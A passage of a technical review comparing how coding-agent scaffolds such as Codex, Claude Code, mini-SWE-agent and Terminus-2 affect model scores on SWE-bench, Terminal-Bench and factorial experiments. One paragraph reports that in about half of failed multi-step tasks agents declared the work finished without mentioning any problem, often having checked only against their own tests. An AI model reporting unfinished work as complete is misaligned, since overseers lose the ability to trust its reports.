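The gaps for mini and nano are about 91 and 107 tasks, far more than chance would produce. GPT-5.4's gap is about 31 tasks. If the two scaffolds' outcomes differed on 150 tasks, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, so this gap is probably real too.

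The scaffold also changes which model seems to offer the best value for money. GPT-5.4 nano scores less than three points below the full GPT-5.4 in Codex, but 13 points below it in Terminus-2.

CAIS's Codex scores are still up to 3.7 points below OpenAI's own. Two organisations' scores can therefore differ by nearly as much as the gap between scaffolds for GPT-5.4, even when both organisations use Codex. The closed leaks may account for some of this difference.

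For the older GPT-5, CAIS reports a gap of about 25 points but not the two scores behind it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI agents, compared Codex and Claude Code with its own scaffolds and found no advantage for Codex with GPT-5 or for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5. The gap CAIS reports may therefore not mean that GPT-5 depends heavily on Codex. METR measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Its scaffolds included ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts and reads the result, and Triframe, which adds an adviser that the agent consults before every action.

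METR used different tasks from CAIS's, and time horizons are too imprecise to reveal a small difference. But if GPT-5's performance depended on Codex as much as CAIS's gap implies, METR's comparison would probably have shown it. The gap is more likely due to Terminus-2 being a poor fit for GPT-5.

Claude models don't seem to have this trouble with Terminus-2. CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.3 points above Anthropic's own score. Because the two scores come from different publishers, they don't establish that Terminus-2 is better for Claude, but they make it unlikely that Terminus-2 lowers Claude's scores much.

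### SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent with seven models

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) contains the best test of whether scaffold gaps persist on a harder benchmark. To get fair baselines for its new open coding model, Alibaba's Qwen team ran that model and reran six others in SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The team allowed 300 turns per task and removed the repositories' later history. SWE-agent is not the native scaffold of any of these models, but it has editing tools that mini-SWE-agent lacks.

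In the table, each pair of scores gives SWE-agent first. A positive gap means that SWE-agent scored higher.

| Model | Verified (%) | Gap in points (log-odds) | Pro (%) | Gap in points (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 / 77.8 | 0.4 (0.02) | 51.6 / 50.2 | 1.4 (0.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 / 68.4 | 7.6 (0.38) | 50.5 / 43.0 | 7.5 (0.30) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2 / 67.2 | 3.0 (0.14) | 46.0 / 32.4 | 13.6 (0.58) |
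| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 / 70.4 | 3.8 (0.19) | 45.1 / 39.4 | 5.7 (0.23) |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 / 70.4 | 4.4 (0.22) | 40.8 / 39.1 | 1.7 (0.07) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.2 / 70.8 | 2.4 (0.12) | 47.3 / 42.8 | 4.5 (0.18) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 / 71.1 | −0.5 (−0.02) | 42.7 / 38.7 | 4.0 (0.17) |

SWE-agent scored higher than the other scaffold with all seven models on SWE-bench Pro. The average gap between the two scaffolds rose from 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified to 5.5 on Pro, the harder benchmark.

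It is less clear whether the advantage grew. The average rose from 0.15 to 0.23 in log-odds, but nearly all of the increase comes from DeepSeek-V3.2. Without that model, the average rose only from 0.15 to 0.17. That is close to a constant advantage in log-odds, so the gaps in percentage points are wider on Pro mainly because scores there are nearer to 50%.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, the scaffold seems to matter more as tasks get harder. The gap between its scores in the two scaffolds was 3.0 points on Verified, 6.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 13.6 on Pro, roughly doubling in log-odds each time. But this is only one model in seven, and MiniMax-M2.1's gap shrank, so the evidence for a general rule is weak.

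These reruns also make it unlikely that SWE-agent's tools hold strong models back, as the order of the rows on Scale AI's leaderboard could suggest. Opus 4.5 scored 51.6% when the Qwen team ran it in SWE-agent, 5.7 points above Scale AI's score in nominally the same scaffold, so Scale AI's limits or its version of SWE-agent are a more likely cause. (The Qwen team's score may also be the source of the 51.6% that an aggregator page lists for SWE-agent.)

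Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro seems to hardly change with the scaffold. Its two scores here and the earlier ones from CAIS, Joobandi and Anthropic all lie between 49.8% and 52.0%, across at least six scaffolds. The six-point range on the public leaderboards was due to Scale AI's one low score.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses more than Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro when it moves to the minimal scaffold, even though Anthropic released the two models only about two months apart. In SWE-agent, which has editing tools, Sonnet 4.5 scored just 1.1 points below Opus 4.5, but in mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't, it scored 7.2 points below. Sonnet 4.5 also lost 7.6 points on Verified and 5.9 on Multilingual when it moved to mini-SWE-agent, so one unlucky run can't be the reason.

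### Longer tasks

A scaffold might matter more when the agent has to plan and keep track of a larger change. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) tested native scaffolds on 53 such tasks, built from recent changes to SGLang, a program that serves language models to users. The median reference solution changes 553 lines across seven files, compared with an average of 107 lines across four files on SWE-bench Pro. Agents have up to 210 minutes and can't reach the project's public code.

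Williams and colleagues ran 11 models in mini-SWE-agent. They then ran the two best, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in their native scaffolds at the same maximum reasoning effort, with three runs in each.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Native scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) |

Three runs of 53 tasks make 159 attempts, so GPT-5.6 Sol passed three fewer attempts in Codex and Opus 5 passed nine fewer in Claude Code. With so few tasks, both differences could be chance. Native scaffolds could have a small advantage or a small disadvantage, but an advantage as large as the 15 points nano gained in Codex would probably have been visible.

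The comparison was slightly unequal because agents had to stop after 350 steps in mini-SWE-agent but not in the native scaffolds. This can't have mattered much, since only 27 of the 1,749 attempts in the main comparison failed at that limit. The choice of models may have biased the comparison in the other direction. Williams and colleagues selected the two configurations with the highest of 31 scores in mini-SWE-agent, and top scores are usually partly due to luck. New runs in mini-SWE-agent might have scored a little lower and narrowed Opus 5's gap.

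Both native scaffolds finished sooner than mini-SWE-agent but cost more per task. Vals AI had found the opposite cost difference on SWE-bench Verified, where mini-SWE-agent was two to three times as expensive, so neither kind of scaffold is reliably cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol generated more output tokens in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, while Opus 5 generated fewer in Claude Code but processed more new input.

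The native scaffolds didn't outperform the minimal one on long tasks, which is a little surprising because a tool like Claude Code can summarise a session that has become too long for the model. Large context windows may have made summarising less useful. Opus 5 can hold a million tokens, and its average attempt in mini-SWE-agent took 134 steps and produced 122,000 tokens of output, so it may seldom have filled its window. A model with a smaller window could benefit more from summarising, but Williams and colleagues didn't test one in a second scaffold.

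Williams and colleagues cite the DeepSWE benchmark's pilot comparison as finding no advantage for native scaffolds. Other summaries can be read as showing that native scaffolds scored the same or higher, so the pilot adds little evidence on which kind is better.

Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page describes a practical obstacle to more tests like these. DeepSWE's tasks have no internet access, and on such tasks Harbor, a common framework for running agents in containers, blocks all outgoing traffic, including a native scaffold's calls to its model. Datacurve wrote its own version of Harbor, called Pier, which opens only the connections each scaffold needs. Pier can run Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, but the leaderboard uses only mini-SWE-agent.

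There is even less evidence on work that continues over several requests. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives agents 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on the same codebase. In one, the agent writes a Lua interpreter and then updates it for four later versions of the language. Each step starts from the agent's own code, so early mistakes carry forward. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step of a task in 18.5% of its attempts.

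This low score leaves plenty of room for a better scaffold to improve it, but Zeng and colleagues ran each of their nine models in only one scaffold. Five ran in Claude Code, two in Codex, one in mini-SWE-agent and one in Grok Build. Gemini 4 Argon in mini-SWE-agent tied with GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex at 10.1%, so a minimal scaffold can at least produce a competitive score.

Zeng and colleagues found that only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. In 52%, the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no problem. Successful runs of the same steps differed mainly in what the agent checked its work against, such as an independent implementation instead of tests it had written itself. A scaffold that made agents do this kind of independent check before stopping might recover some of the failed steps, but they did not try this.

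### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of command-line work than repository repair. Its developers also built the Terminus-2 scaffold. The Qwen team ran its models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in several scaffolds, including Terminus-2 and the team's own Qwen Code. Terminus-2 appears twice in the results because it can take the model's commands in either XML or JSON.

| Model | Terminus-2, XML / JSON | Claude Code | Qwen Code |
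|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4% / 57.3% | 53.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.7% / 51.7% | 41.6% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 34.2% / 36.2% | 30.9% | 25.8% |

All three models scored highest in the minimal scaffold, Terminus-2, and the Qwen model scored lowest in Qwen Code. The Claude scores all match whole numbers of tasks, so they probably come from one attempt at each task. Opus 4.5 solved three or four fewer tasks in Claude Code than in Terminus-2, which could easily be chance, and Sonnet 4.5 solved nine fewer.

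Faulty tasks may have contributed to these differences. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1 and reran several pairings of model and scaffold. The largest improvement was 12.1%, for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which is more than the 10 points Sonnet 4.5 lost in that scaffold on version 2.0. Sonnet 4.5 might not have gained as much from the repairs, but its loss is poor evidence against Claude Code.

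On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, models score higher in their developers' scaffolds than in the minimal Terminus-2: GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus-2, and Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus-2. Each score has a margin of about two points, so only GPT-5.5's difference clearly exceeds the uncertainty. The reversal from version 2.0 could come from the repaired tasks, newer models or newer scaffold releases.

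Terminal-Bench 3.0 would have been a better test of scaffold effects, since the best models scored only about 34% on it at release, but its announcement gives each model's score in only one scaffold.

A paired run on identical tasks may not hold everything else constant. Epoch AI points out that some native tools set or adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator can't see or correct. If Codex made GPT-5.5 think longer than Terminus-2 did, part of Codex's five-point lead would come from the extra computation. Codex users would still get better results, but those results wouldn't show that Codex has better tools.

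### Why some models need their native scaffold

One common explanation is that developers train a model on the tools of its own scaffold. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks strengthens whatever behaviour led to success, so a model that always edits files with the same tool learns to use that tool's exact format. In another scaffold, it may have to make the same edit with a shell command or wrap the new code in a different format, such as JSON, where quotation marks and line breaks must be escaped. A model that rarely practised this can make mistakes even when it has found the right fix.

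The Qwen team has direct evidence that training can make a model's performance depend on the scaffold. When the team trained models on more sessions from one scaffold, their scores in that scaffold kept rising, but the improvement carried over only weakly to others. Training on OpenHands sessions helped little in SWE-agent, while training on SWE-agent sessions helped moderately in OpenHands. In a separate experiment, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose when the team increased the number of tool formats in the training data while keeping the amount of data constant.

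The paired runs don't support training on the native scaffold as the main cause of the score differences, since models would then usually do best in that scaffold. Opus 4.5 gained nothing from Claude Code in METR's tests, Opus 5 scored lower in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Serve, and Qwen3-Coder-Next had its lowest score in Qwen Code. Developers may now train models on enough different scaffolds that the native one gives little advantage.

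Training a model in several scaffolds doesn't remove every gap either. Qwen3-Coder-Next was trained partly on sessions from SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, and its scores in the three were within 0.7 points of each other on Verified. But on SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 64.3% in OpenHands and 56.2% in mini-SWE-agent, and on Pro it scored 4.0 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in SWE-agent. Dedicated tools therefore seem to have helped this model on the harder benchmarks, even though it had also been trained with a bare command line. However, the amount of training in each scaffold may have differed.

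GPT models in Codex seem to provide the strongest support for native-tool training, but whether they score higher in Codex or in a minimal scaffold depends on which minimal scaffold is used. The next table adds Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified scores for GPT-5.5 to the results above.

| Model | Benchmark | Minimal scaffold | Codex's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Pro | Terminus-2 | About 25 |
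| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | Terminus-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus-2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | −6.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Serve | mini-SWE-agent | −1.9 |

Codex scores higher than Terminus-2 in every comparison and lower than mini-SWE-agent in both. This could be a coincidence, because the benchmarks and models differ too. But a problem specific to running GPT models in Terminus-2 would explain the pattern, whereas a general need for Codex's tools would not, because both minimal scaffolds give the model little more than a command line.

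The format of the commands is a plausible cause. The Qwen team tested how accurately ten models followed the tool formats of five unnamed coding tools. GPT-5.2 had the lowest average, 49%, with a range of 14% to 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 85%. The test came from a competitor. Real scaffolds also often let a model correct a malformed command, so lower accuracy doesn't translate directly into lost tasks. Still, the results suggest that GPT models of that period were unusually sensitive to unfamiliar formats.

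Formats can't explain everything, however. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best average on that test, 94%, yet its SWE-bench Pro score was still 13.6 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in SWE-agent. Unless the model has particular trouble with mini-SWE-agent's format, the missing editing tools or some other difference must have caused most of that loss.

Smaller models may also need more structure. CAIS's results for the GPT-5.4 family fit this idea well, because the gap between Codex and Terminus-2 grows from 4 points for the full model to 12 and 15 for the smaller ones. The three models belong to one generation, so their age can't explain the difference. But small models may instead be worse at adapting to an unfamiliar format, in which case a familiar format would help them more than extra structure.

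In the Qwen team's comparison of open models, smaller models did not appear to depend more on SWE-agent's tools. Qwen3-Coder-Next uses 3 billion of its parameters at a time and lost 4.0 points on SWE-bench Pro without those tools. MiniMax-M2.1 uses 10 billion and lost 1.7, while DeepSeek-V3.2 uses 37 billion and had the largest loss. These models come from different developers with different training methods, which could hide an effect of size, but size alone is a poor predictor of how much a model needs its scaffold.

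The remaining explanation is that newer models are better with a plain command line. With the benchmark, the team and both scaffolds unchanged, the gap fell from about 25 points for GPT-5 to 4.2 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, the two most recent models compared, also did at least as well in mini-SWE-agent as in their native scaffolds. But a recent release date is evidently not enough to close the gap, since mini and nano are as new as GPT-5.4 and still have large gaps, and Sonnet 4.5 is nearly as new as Opus 4.5.

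The fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 also has more than one possible cause. The newer model may be better at solving problems without special tools, or OpenAI may have trained it on a wider range of formats, as the Qwen team did with its model. General improvement would make elaborate tools less useful over time, whereas a change in training could make any one model more or less dependent on a particular scaffold.

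Running GPT-5 and the three GPT-5.4 models in mini-SWE-agent, on the same tasks and with CAIS's settings, would help distinguish between some of these explanations. If the small models and GPT-5 scored about as well as they do in Codex, Terminus-2's interface would be the problem. If they still lost 12 points or more, they would probably need something that Codex provides and a command line doesn't. A run in SWE-agent, which has editing tools but isn't OpenAI's own, could show whether any good set of tools is enough or whether the models depend on the ones they were trained with.

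## Experiments that cross several models with several scaffolds

When a model scores higher in one scaffold than in another, the first scaffold may be better in general or may only suit that model. A factorial experiment can separate these possibilities because it runs every chosen model in every chosen scaffold on the same tasks. It also shows whether scores change more with the scaffold or with the model. Two experiments seem to contradict each other on this. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as models, while *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 0.3% of the variance in outcomes to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model.

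### Designs and scores

These two experiments and two others cover a wide range of tasks and scaffolds:

| Tasks | Models × scaffolds | Attempts per task | Spread for each model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from SWE-bench Verified | 3 × 3 | 2 | 8.5, 8.5, 13.0 |
| 350 in Claw-SWE-Bench | 3 × 7 | 3 | 10.2, 10.2, 24.3 |
| 50 from Terminal-Bench Pro | 2 × 3 | 1 | 2.0, 8.0 |
| 642 in SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 0.9, 1.7, 7.5 |

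The position paper tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 Verified tasks in three purpose-built scaffolds. The minimal scaffold keeps every earlier step in the context, passes on raw error messages and doesn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one condenses old steps, offers fewer tools and retries after errors. The full one also checks each step, looks for loops and can return to an earlier point in the session. All three models scored lowest in the minimal scaffold and highest in the full one. GLM-5.1 rose from 52.5% to 65.5%, GPT-5.4 from 55.0% to 63.5%, and Kimi K2.6 from 52.0% to 60.5%.

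These scores are low for Verified. The Qwen team had measured 71% to 73% for the older Kimi K2.5 on the full benchmark, with up to 300 turns per task. Here the agents had at most 50 steps and 4,096 tokens per response, which probably lowered the scores of all three scaffolds. Even the full scaffold may poorly represent a product such as Codex.

The two runs of each pairing also never differ by more than one task, which is surprising because two runs of one agent on 100 tasks would typically differ by three or four. The paper calls the reported runs "final runs", which could mean there were earlier ones. Still, a lead of 8.5 points or more in the same direction for all three models is unlikely to be chance.

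Zheng and colleagues used general-purpose scaffolds, built for everyday assistance as well as coding. Of their 350 tasks, 300 come from SWE-bench Multilingual and 50 from SWE-bench Verified. Every agent had an hour per task and could not access the web or the repository's later history. The table shows the average score over three runs and the cost of one full run.

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
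|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% ($389) | 62.8% ($104) | 81.7% ($36) |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% ($338) | 60.9% ($87) | 79.8% ($50) |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% ($391) | 58.3% ($69) | 76.1% ($99) |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% ($513) | 56.8% ($91) | 76.5% ($41) |
| nanobot | 68.7% ($525) | 52.5% ($175) | 79.6% ($78) |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7% ($190) | 45.1% ($49) | 74.9% ($13) |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% ($86) | 38.5% ($39) | 71.5% ($12) |

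With 350 tasks and three runs, each average should have a random error of about one point, so the large gaps are real. They depend heavily on GenericAgent, which its developers designed to use few tokens, and on Meta-Harness, an automatically revised version of it. Without those two, the spreads fall to 4.4 points for GLM 5.1, 10.3 for Qwen 3.6-flash and 5.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in the open-source scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. The 50 tasks came from Terminal-Bench Pro and included debugging, building software, training models and solving puzzles. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in the other two scaffolds. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. MiniMax's eight-point gap amounts to four tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points, so the true effect could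 be negligible or large.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* compares mini-SWE-agent with Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 95.6% and 97.7% with all three scaffolds. Of the six pairwise comparisons between scaffolds for these two models, only OpenCode's 11-task lead over Pi with Kimi K3 was significant (p = 0.03), and that could easily be chance after so many tests. Inkling, a weaker open model, scored 91.6% with OpenCode, 89.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 84.1% with Pi. It solved 48 fewer tasks with Pi than with OpenCode and 37 fewer than with mini-SWE-agent, and these differences are far too large to be chance.

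### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

The position paper's ratio compares two averages. The first takes the variance of each model's scores across the scaffolds and averages it over the models. The second takes the variance of the scores within each scaffold and averages it over the scaffolds. On the 100 Verified tasks, these averages are 18.48 and 2.37 squared points, which gives the ratio of 7.8. Applying the same calculation to the other experiments gives ratios below 1:

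| Tasks | Range of the models' average scores (points) | Range of the scaffolds' average scores (points) | Scaffold variance / model variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| 50 from Terminal-Bench Pro | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.69 |
| 350 in Claw-SWE-Bench | 23.6 | 14.9 | 0.29 |
| 642 in SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 0.22 |

The ratio can be linked to V2's percentages with a little algebra. Let S be the variance of the scaffolds' average scores, M the variance of the models' average scores, and I the variance due to the interaction, meaning how well particular models and scaffolds suit each other. Then:

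ratio = (S + I) / (M + I)

*MedicalHarness* (2026), which applies the same measures to medical tasks, notes that both averages include the interaction, so only S and M determine which is larger. V2 attributes 0.29% of the variance in outcomes to the scaffold, 2.65% to the model and 0.36% to the interaction. Adding the interaction to each of the other two gives a ratio of 0.65 / 3.01, or 0.22, the same as the ratio calculated from the scores.

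V2's percentages look small because they are shares of the variance in single attempts, each of which either passes or fails. The task explains 32% of that variance, and most of the rest is variation between attempts. If one scaffold solved 60% of tasks and another 50%, the difference would matter to developers but would explain only about 1% of the variance in single outcomes. The 0.3% for scaffolds is therefore not evidence that their effect is negligible.

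When the position paper's scores are converted to the same scale, with an average score of 58%, its scaffolds account for about 0.7% of the variance in single outcomes and its models for about 0.02%. The scaffold's share is a little over twice V2's, but the model's share is less than a hundredth of V2's. The results of the two experiments therefore differ mainly in how much the models vary.

They disagree on this because the position paper chose three models that were almost tied on a public coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. Their averages in the experiment were also within two points of each other. If those averages had been evenly spaced over ten points, with everything else unchanged, the variances due to model and scaffold would have been equal. A wider range would have made the model matter more than the scaffold.

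The choice of scaffolds also affects the ratio. Leaving out the minimal scaffold, which lacks ordinary features such as retrying a failed tool call, reduces the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3. In Claw-SWE-Bench, leaving out GenericAgent and its revised version reduces the ratio from 0.29 to 0.09. An experimenter can raise the ratio by adding one poor scaffold or lower it by adding one poor model.

In a larger experiment, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each pairing of model and scaffold had 900 attempts. The ratio is about 0.04 for the 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds, but about 2.2 for the three best models alone (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol). Both calculations use the same tasks, scaffolds and grading, so choosing closely matched models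 is enough to reverse the conclusion.

Most of the scaffold variance among those three models comes from Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7 to 12 points lower in it than in the other scaffolds, while Claude Fable 5.2 had its second-best score there. Without Claude Code, the ratio for the three models falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. These are not coding tasks. Koc also works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the scaffolds, but OpenClaw's average lead over Pi, the next-best scaffold, is only 0.01 points, so this conflict of interest is unlikely to have affected the comparison much.

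The position paper limits its 7.8 figure to models of similar ability. This makes the claim reasonable but partly circular, since models chosen for their similar scores will differ little. The claim can still help a developer choosing among a few nearly equal models, for whom the scaffold may well matter more, but it would be bad advice for someone choosing between a weak and a strong model. In a single run of 11 models in OpenClaw, Zheng and colleagues found scores from 48.6% to 78.0%, a wider range than any model showed across seven scaffolds.

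Even among strong models, whether scores vary more between models or between scaffolds can depend on how many models are compared. The five best models in that run scored within 6.3 points of each other, less than the 10.2 points by which one of them, GLM 5.1, varied across scaffolds. The top seven models spanned 10.9 points, slightly more than GLM 5.1's variation.

### General effects and particular pairings

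On Claw-SWE-Bench, part of the scaffold's effect holds across models. Hermes Agent had the highest score with all three models, OpenClaw the second highest and GenericAgent the lowest. DeepSeek's own scaffold was only fourth best with DeepSeek's model, 5.2 points behind Hermes Agent, so coming from the same company did not give this pair an advantage.

The gaps between scaffolds are less stable. Nanobot was 10.3 points behind Hermes Agent with Qwen 3.6-flash but only 2.1 behind with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The weakest of the three models had by far the largest spread between scaffolds, in percentage points and in log-odds (0.99, against 0.47 and 0.58 for the others). Inkling, the weakest model on V2, also had the largest spread in its group. These results support the idea that weaker models depend more on the scaffold, although each experiment had only three models.

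The position paper's results fit this pattern less neatly, since GLM-5.1 had the largest spread but its average score was between those of the other two models. The models' average scores were too close for this experiment to test the effect of model strength.

Mature coding scaffolds show little general advantage over one another. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that annotators had rated as hardest. Each scaffold scored highest with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for the highest score with the seventh. The scaffolds' average scores across all seven models differed by at most 1.5 points.

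On the easier tasks, where Liu and Han ran four of the models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. This doesn't rule out larger effects with particular models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent, apparently because OpenCode didn't let it continue after some of its responses hit the output limit.

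In *ShellBench*, the interaction between model and scaffold accounts for about 11 times as much variance as the difference between the scaffolds' averages. A ranking of scaffolds by average score would therefore be a poor guide to which scaffold works best with any particular model. For example, Muse Wonder Full scored 56.0% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.9% in Pi and 41.9% in Claude Code.

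A badly suited or very sparse scaffold can lower the scores of many models, while the best choice among good scaffolds often depends on the model. This helps explain why Zheng and colleagues found that one scaffold, GenericAgent, consistently scored worst, while Liu and Han found no consistently worst scaffold. GenericAgent uses fewer tokens but scores lower as a result with every model, whereas all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds are competent coding tools.

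### The same models on harder tasks

SWE-bench Pro differs from Verified in repositories and languages as well as difficulty. V2 allows a more direct test because it marks 51 of its 642 tasks as Hard, and the same nine pairings attempted all of them. The table lists scores in the order mini-SWE-agent, Pi, OpenCode, and gives each spread in points, with its log-odds in brackets.

| Model | All 642 tasks (%) | Spread | Hard tasks solved, of 51 | Spread |
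|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 / 96.6 / 96.4 | 0.9 (0.25) | 43 / 44 / 44 | 2.0 (0.16) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 / 96.0 / 97.7 | 1.7 (0.57) | 45 / 41 / 45 | 7.8 (0.60) |
| Inkling | 89.9 / 84.1 / 91.6 | 7.5 (0.72) | 29 / 21 / 32 | 21.6 (0.88) |

Each model's spread between scaffolds is two to five times as wide on the Hard tasks in percentage points. In log-odds, Kimi K3's spread hardly changes, Inkling's grows a little and GLM-5.3's shrinks. The wider percentage-point gaps are therefore roughly what we would expect if each scaffold's advantage stayed constant in log-odds while scores fell further below 100%.

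The 642 tasks include the Hard ones, which makes the two columns more alike than they would be if they shared no tasks. Removing the Hard tasks from the full set barely changes the result. On the remaining 591, the spreads are 0.30 log-odds for GLM-5.3, 0.59 for Kimi K3 and 0.79 for Inkling.

But 51 tasks with one attempt each can't show that the effect is exactly constant. GLM-5.3's spread on the Hard tasks is only one task, and Kimi K3's is four. Even Inkling's 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.4, so the true value could be close to zero or about twice as large.

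How the V2 team chose the Hard tasks is another complication. A task qualified if at least two of five model families had failed it, and expert review removed three of the 54 candidates. Some tasks may have qualified because agents failed them by chance, not because they were hard. If the selection relied more on failures in one scaffold than in the others, it would also lower that scaffold's score on the Hard tasks. The team then edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 remaining tasks, which could have made some of them easier.

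Liu and Han's difficulty labels avoid the selection problem because human annotators assigned them before any of these models existed. For the four models that ran on both their sets, the spreads between the best and worst of three scaffolds are:

| Model | 445 easier Verified tasks | 45 hardest Verified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4.3 (0.20) | 7.8 (0.39) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.2 (0.49) | 9.5 (0.40) |
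| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.8 (0.13) | 14.4 (0.58) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.36) | 3.7 (0.26) |

(The scores are averages where Liu and Han repeated a run, and Opus 5.5's easier set has only 391 tasks.)

The average spread between scaffolds roughly doubles from 4.3 to 8.9 points, and grows from 0.30 to 0.41 in log-odds. Chance alone would produce a spread of about five points on 45 tasks, even with two runs per scaffold, and much less on the larger set. The growth in log-odds may therefore be mostly noise. Opus 5.5 scored highest with Claude Code on the easier tasks but lowest with it on the hardest.

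DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the clearest exception. With this model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 1.8 points on the easier tasks and 14.4 on the hardest. In two runs with each scaffold on the 45 hardest tasks, the model solved 27 both times in OpenCode, and 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. The Qwen team's reruns had shown a similar pattern with DeepSeek-V3.2, which lost more in mini-SWE-agent as the benchmarks got harder. Mini-SWE-agent may suit DeepSeek models badly on difficult tasks, or these two cases may stand out only because they are the largest differences among many comparisons.

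Hu and colleagues tested whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold when the work is difficult. They ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, from weak to strong, in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode helped weaker models most, as richer scaffolds had on the Verified leaderboard. On two more open-ended benchmarks, where agents write whole programs or use existing repositories to complete a larger job, only sufficiently capable models could make good use of OpenCode's extra features.

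A plausible reason is that fixing a described bug follows a fairly standard routine that a good model can follow with a command line. Building a program leaves more decisions open, and a weak model may waste effort on planning tools or delegation that a strong one can use well. But Hu and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and, for program writing, cut the step limit from 1,000 to 300. Either change could affect how much a more elaborate scaffold helps, so the result may not apply to models as developers normally use them.

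Long tasks don't always produce large score differences between scaffolds, even with strong models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on 36 long tasks in AI research and development. Each model ran three times per scaffold, using Claude Code, its own developer's scaffold and OpenCode. The best of a model's three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, and the ranking of the models never changed. Average scores varied slightly more. Kimi's average was 0.055 higher in its native scaffold than in Claude Code, and 0.046 higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code. The scaffold may have affected Kimi's consistency more than its best performance, although three attempts are few for separating the two.

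### Costs

Scaffolds with nearly equal scores can use very different numbers of tokens. On V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, though its scores differed by 1.6 points. But GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds, so Pi doesn't always save tokens.

Liu and Han also found that the cost difference between scaffolds depends on the model. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much. They trace the differences to the instructions and tool descriptions that a scaffold sends with every step, how much of the history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. A scaffold that sends little text per step can still use the most tokens overall if the model takes more steps in it.

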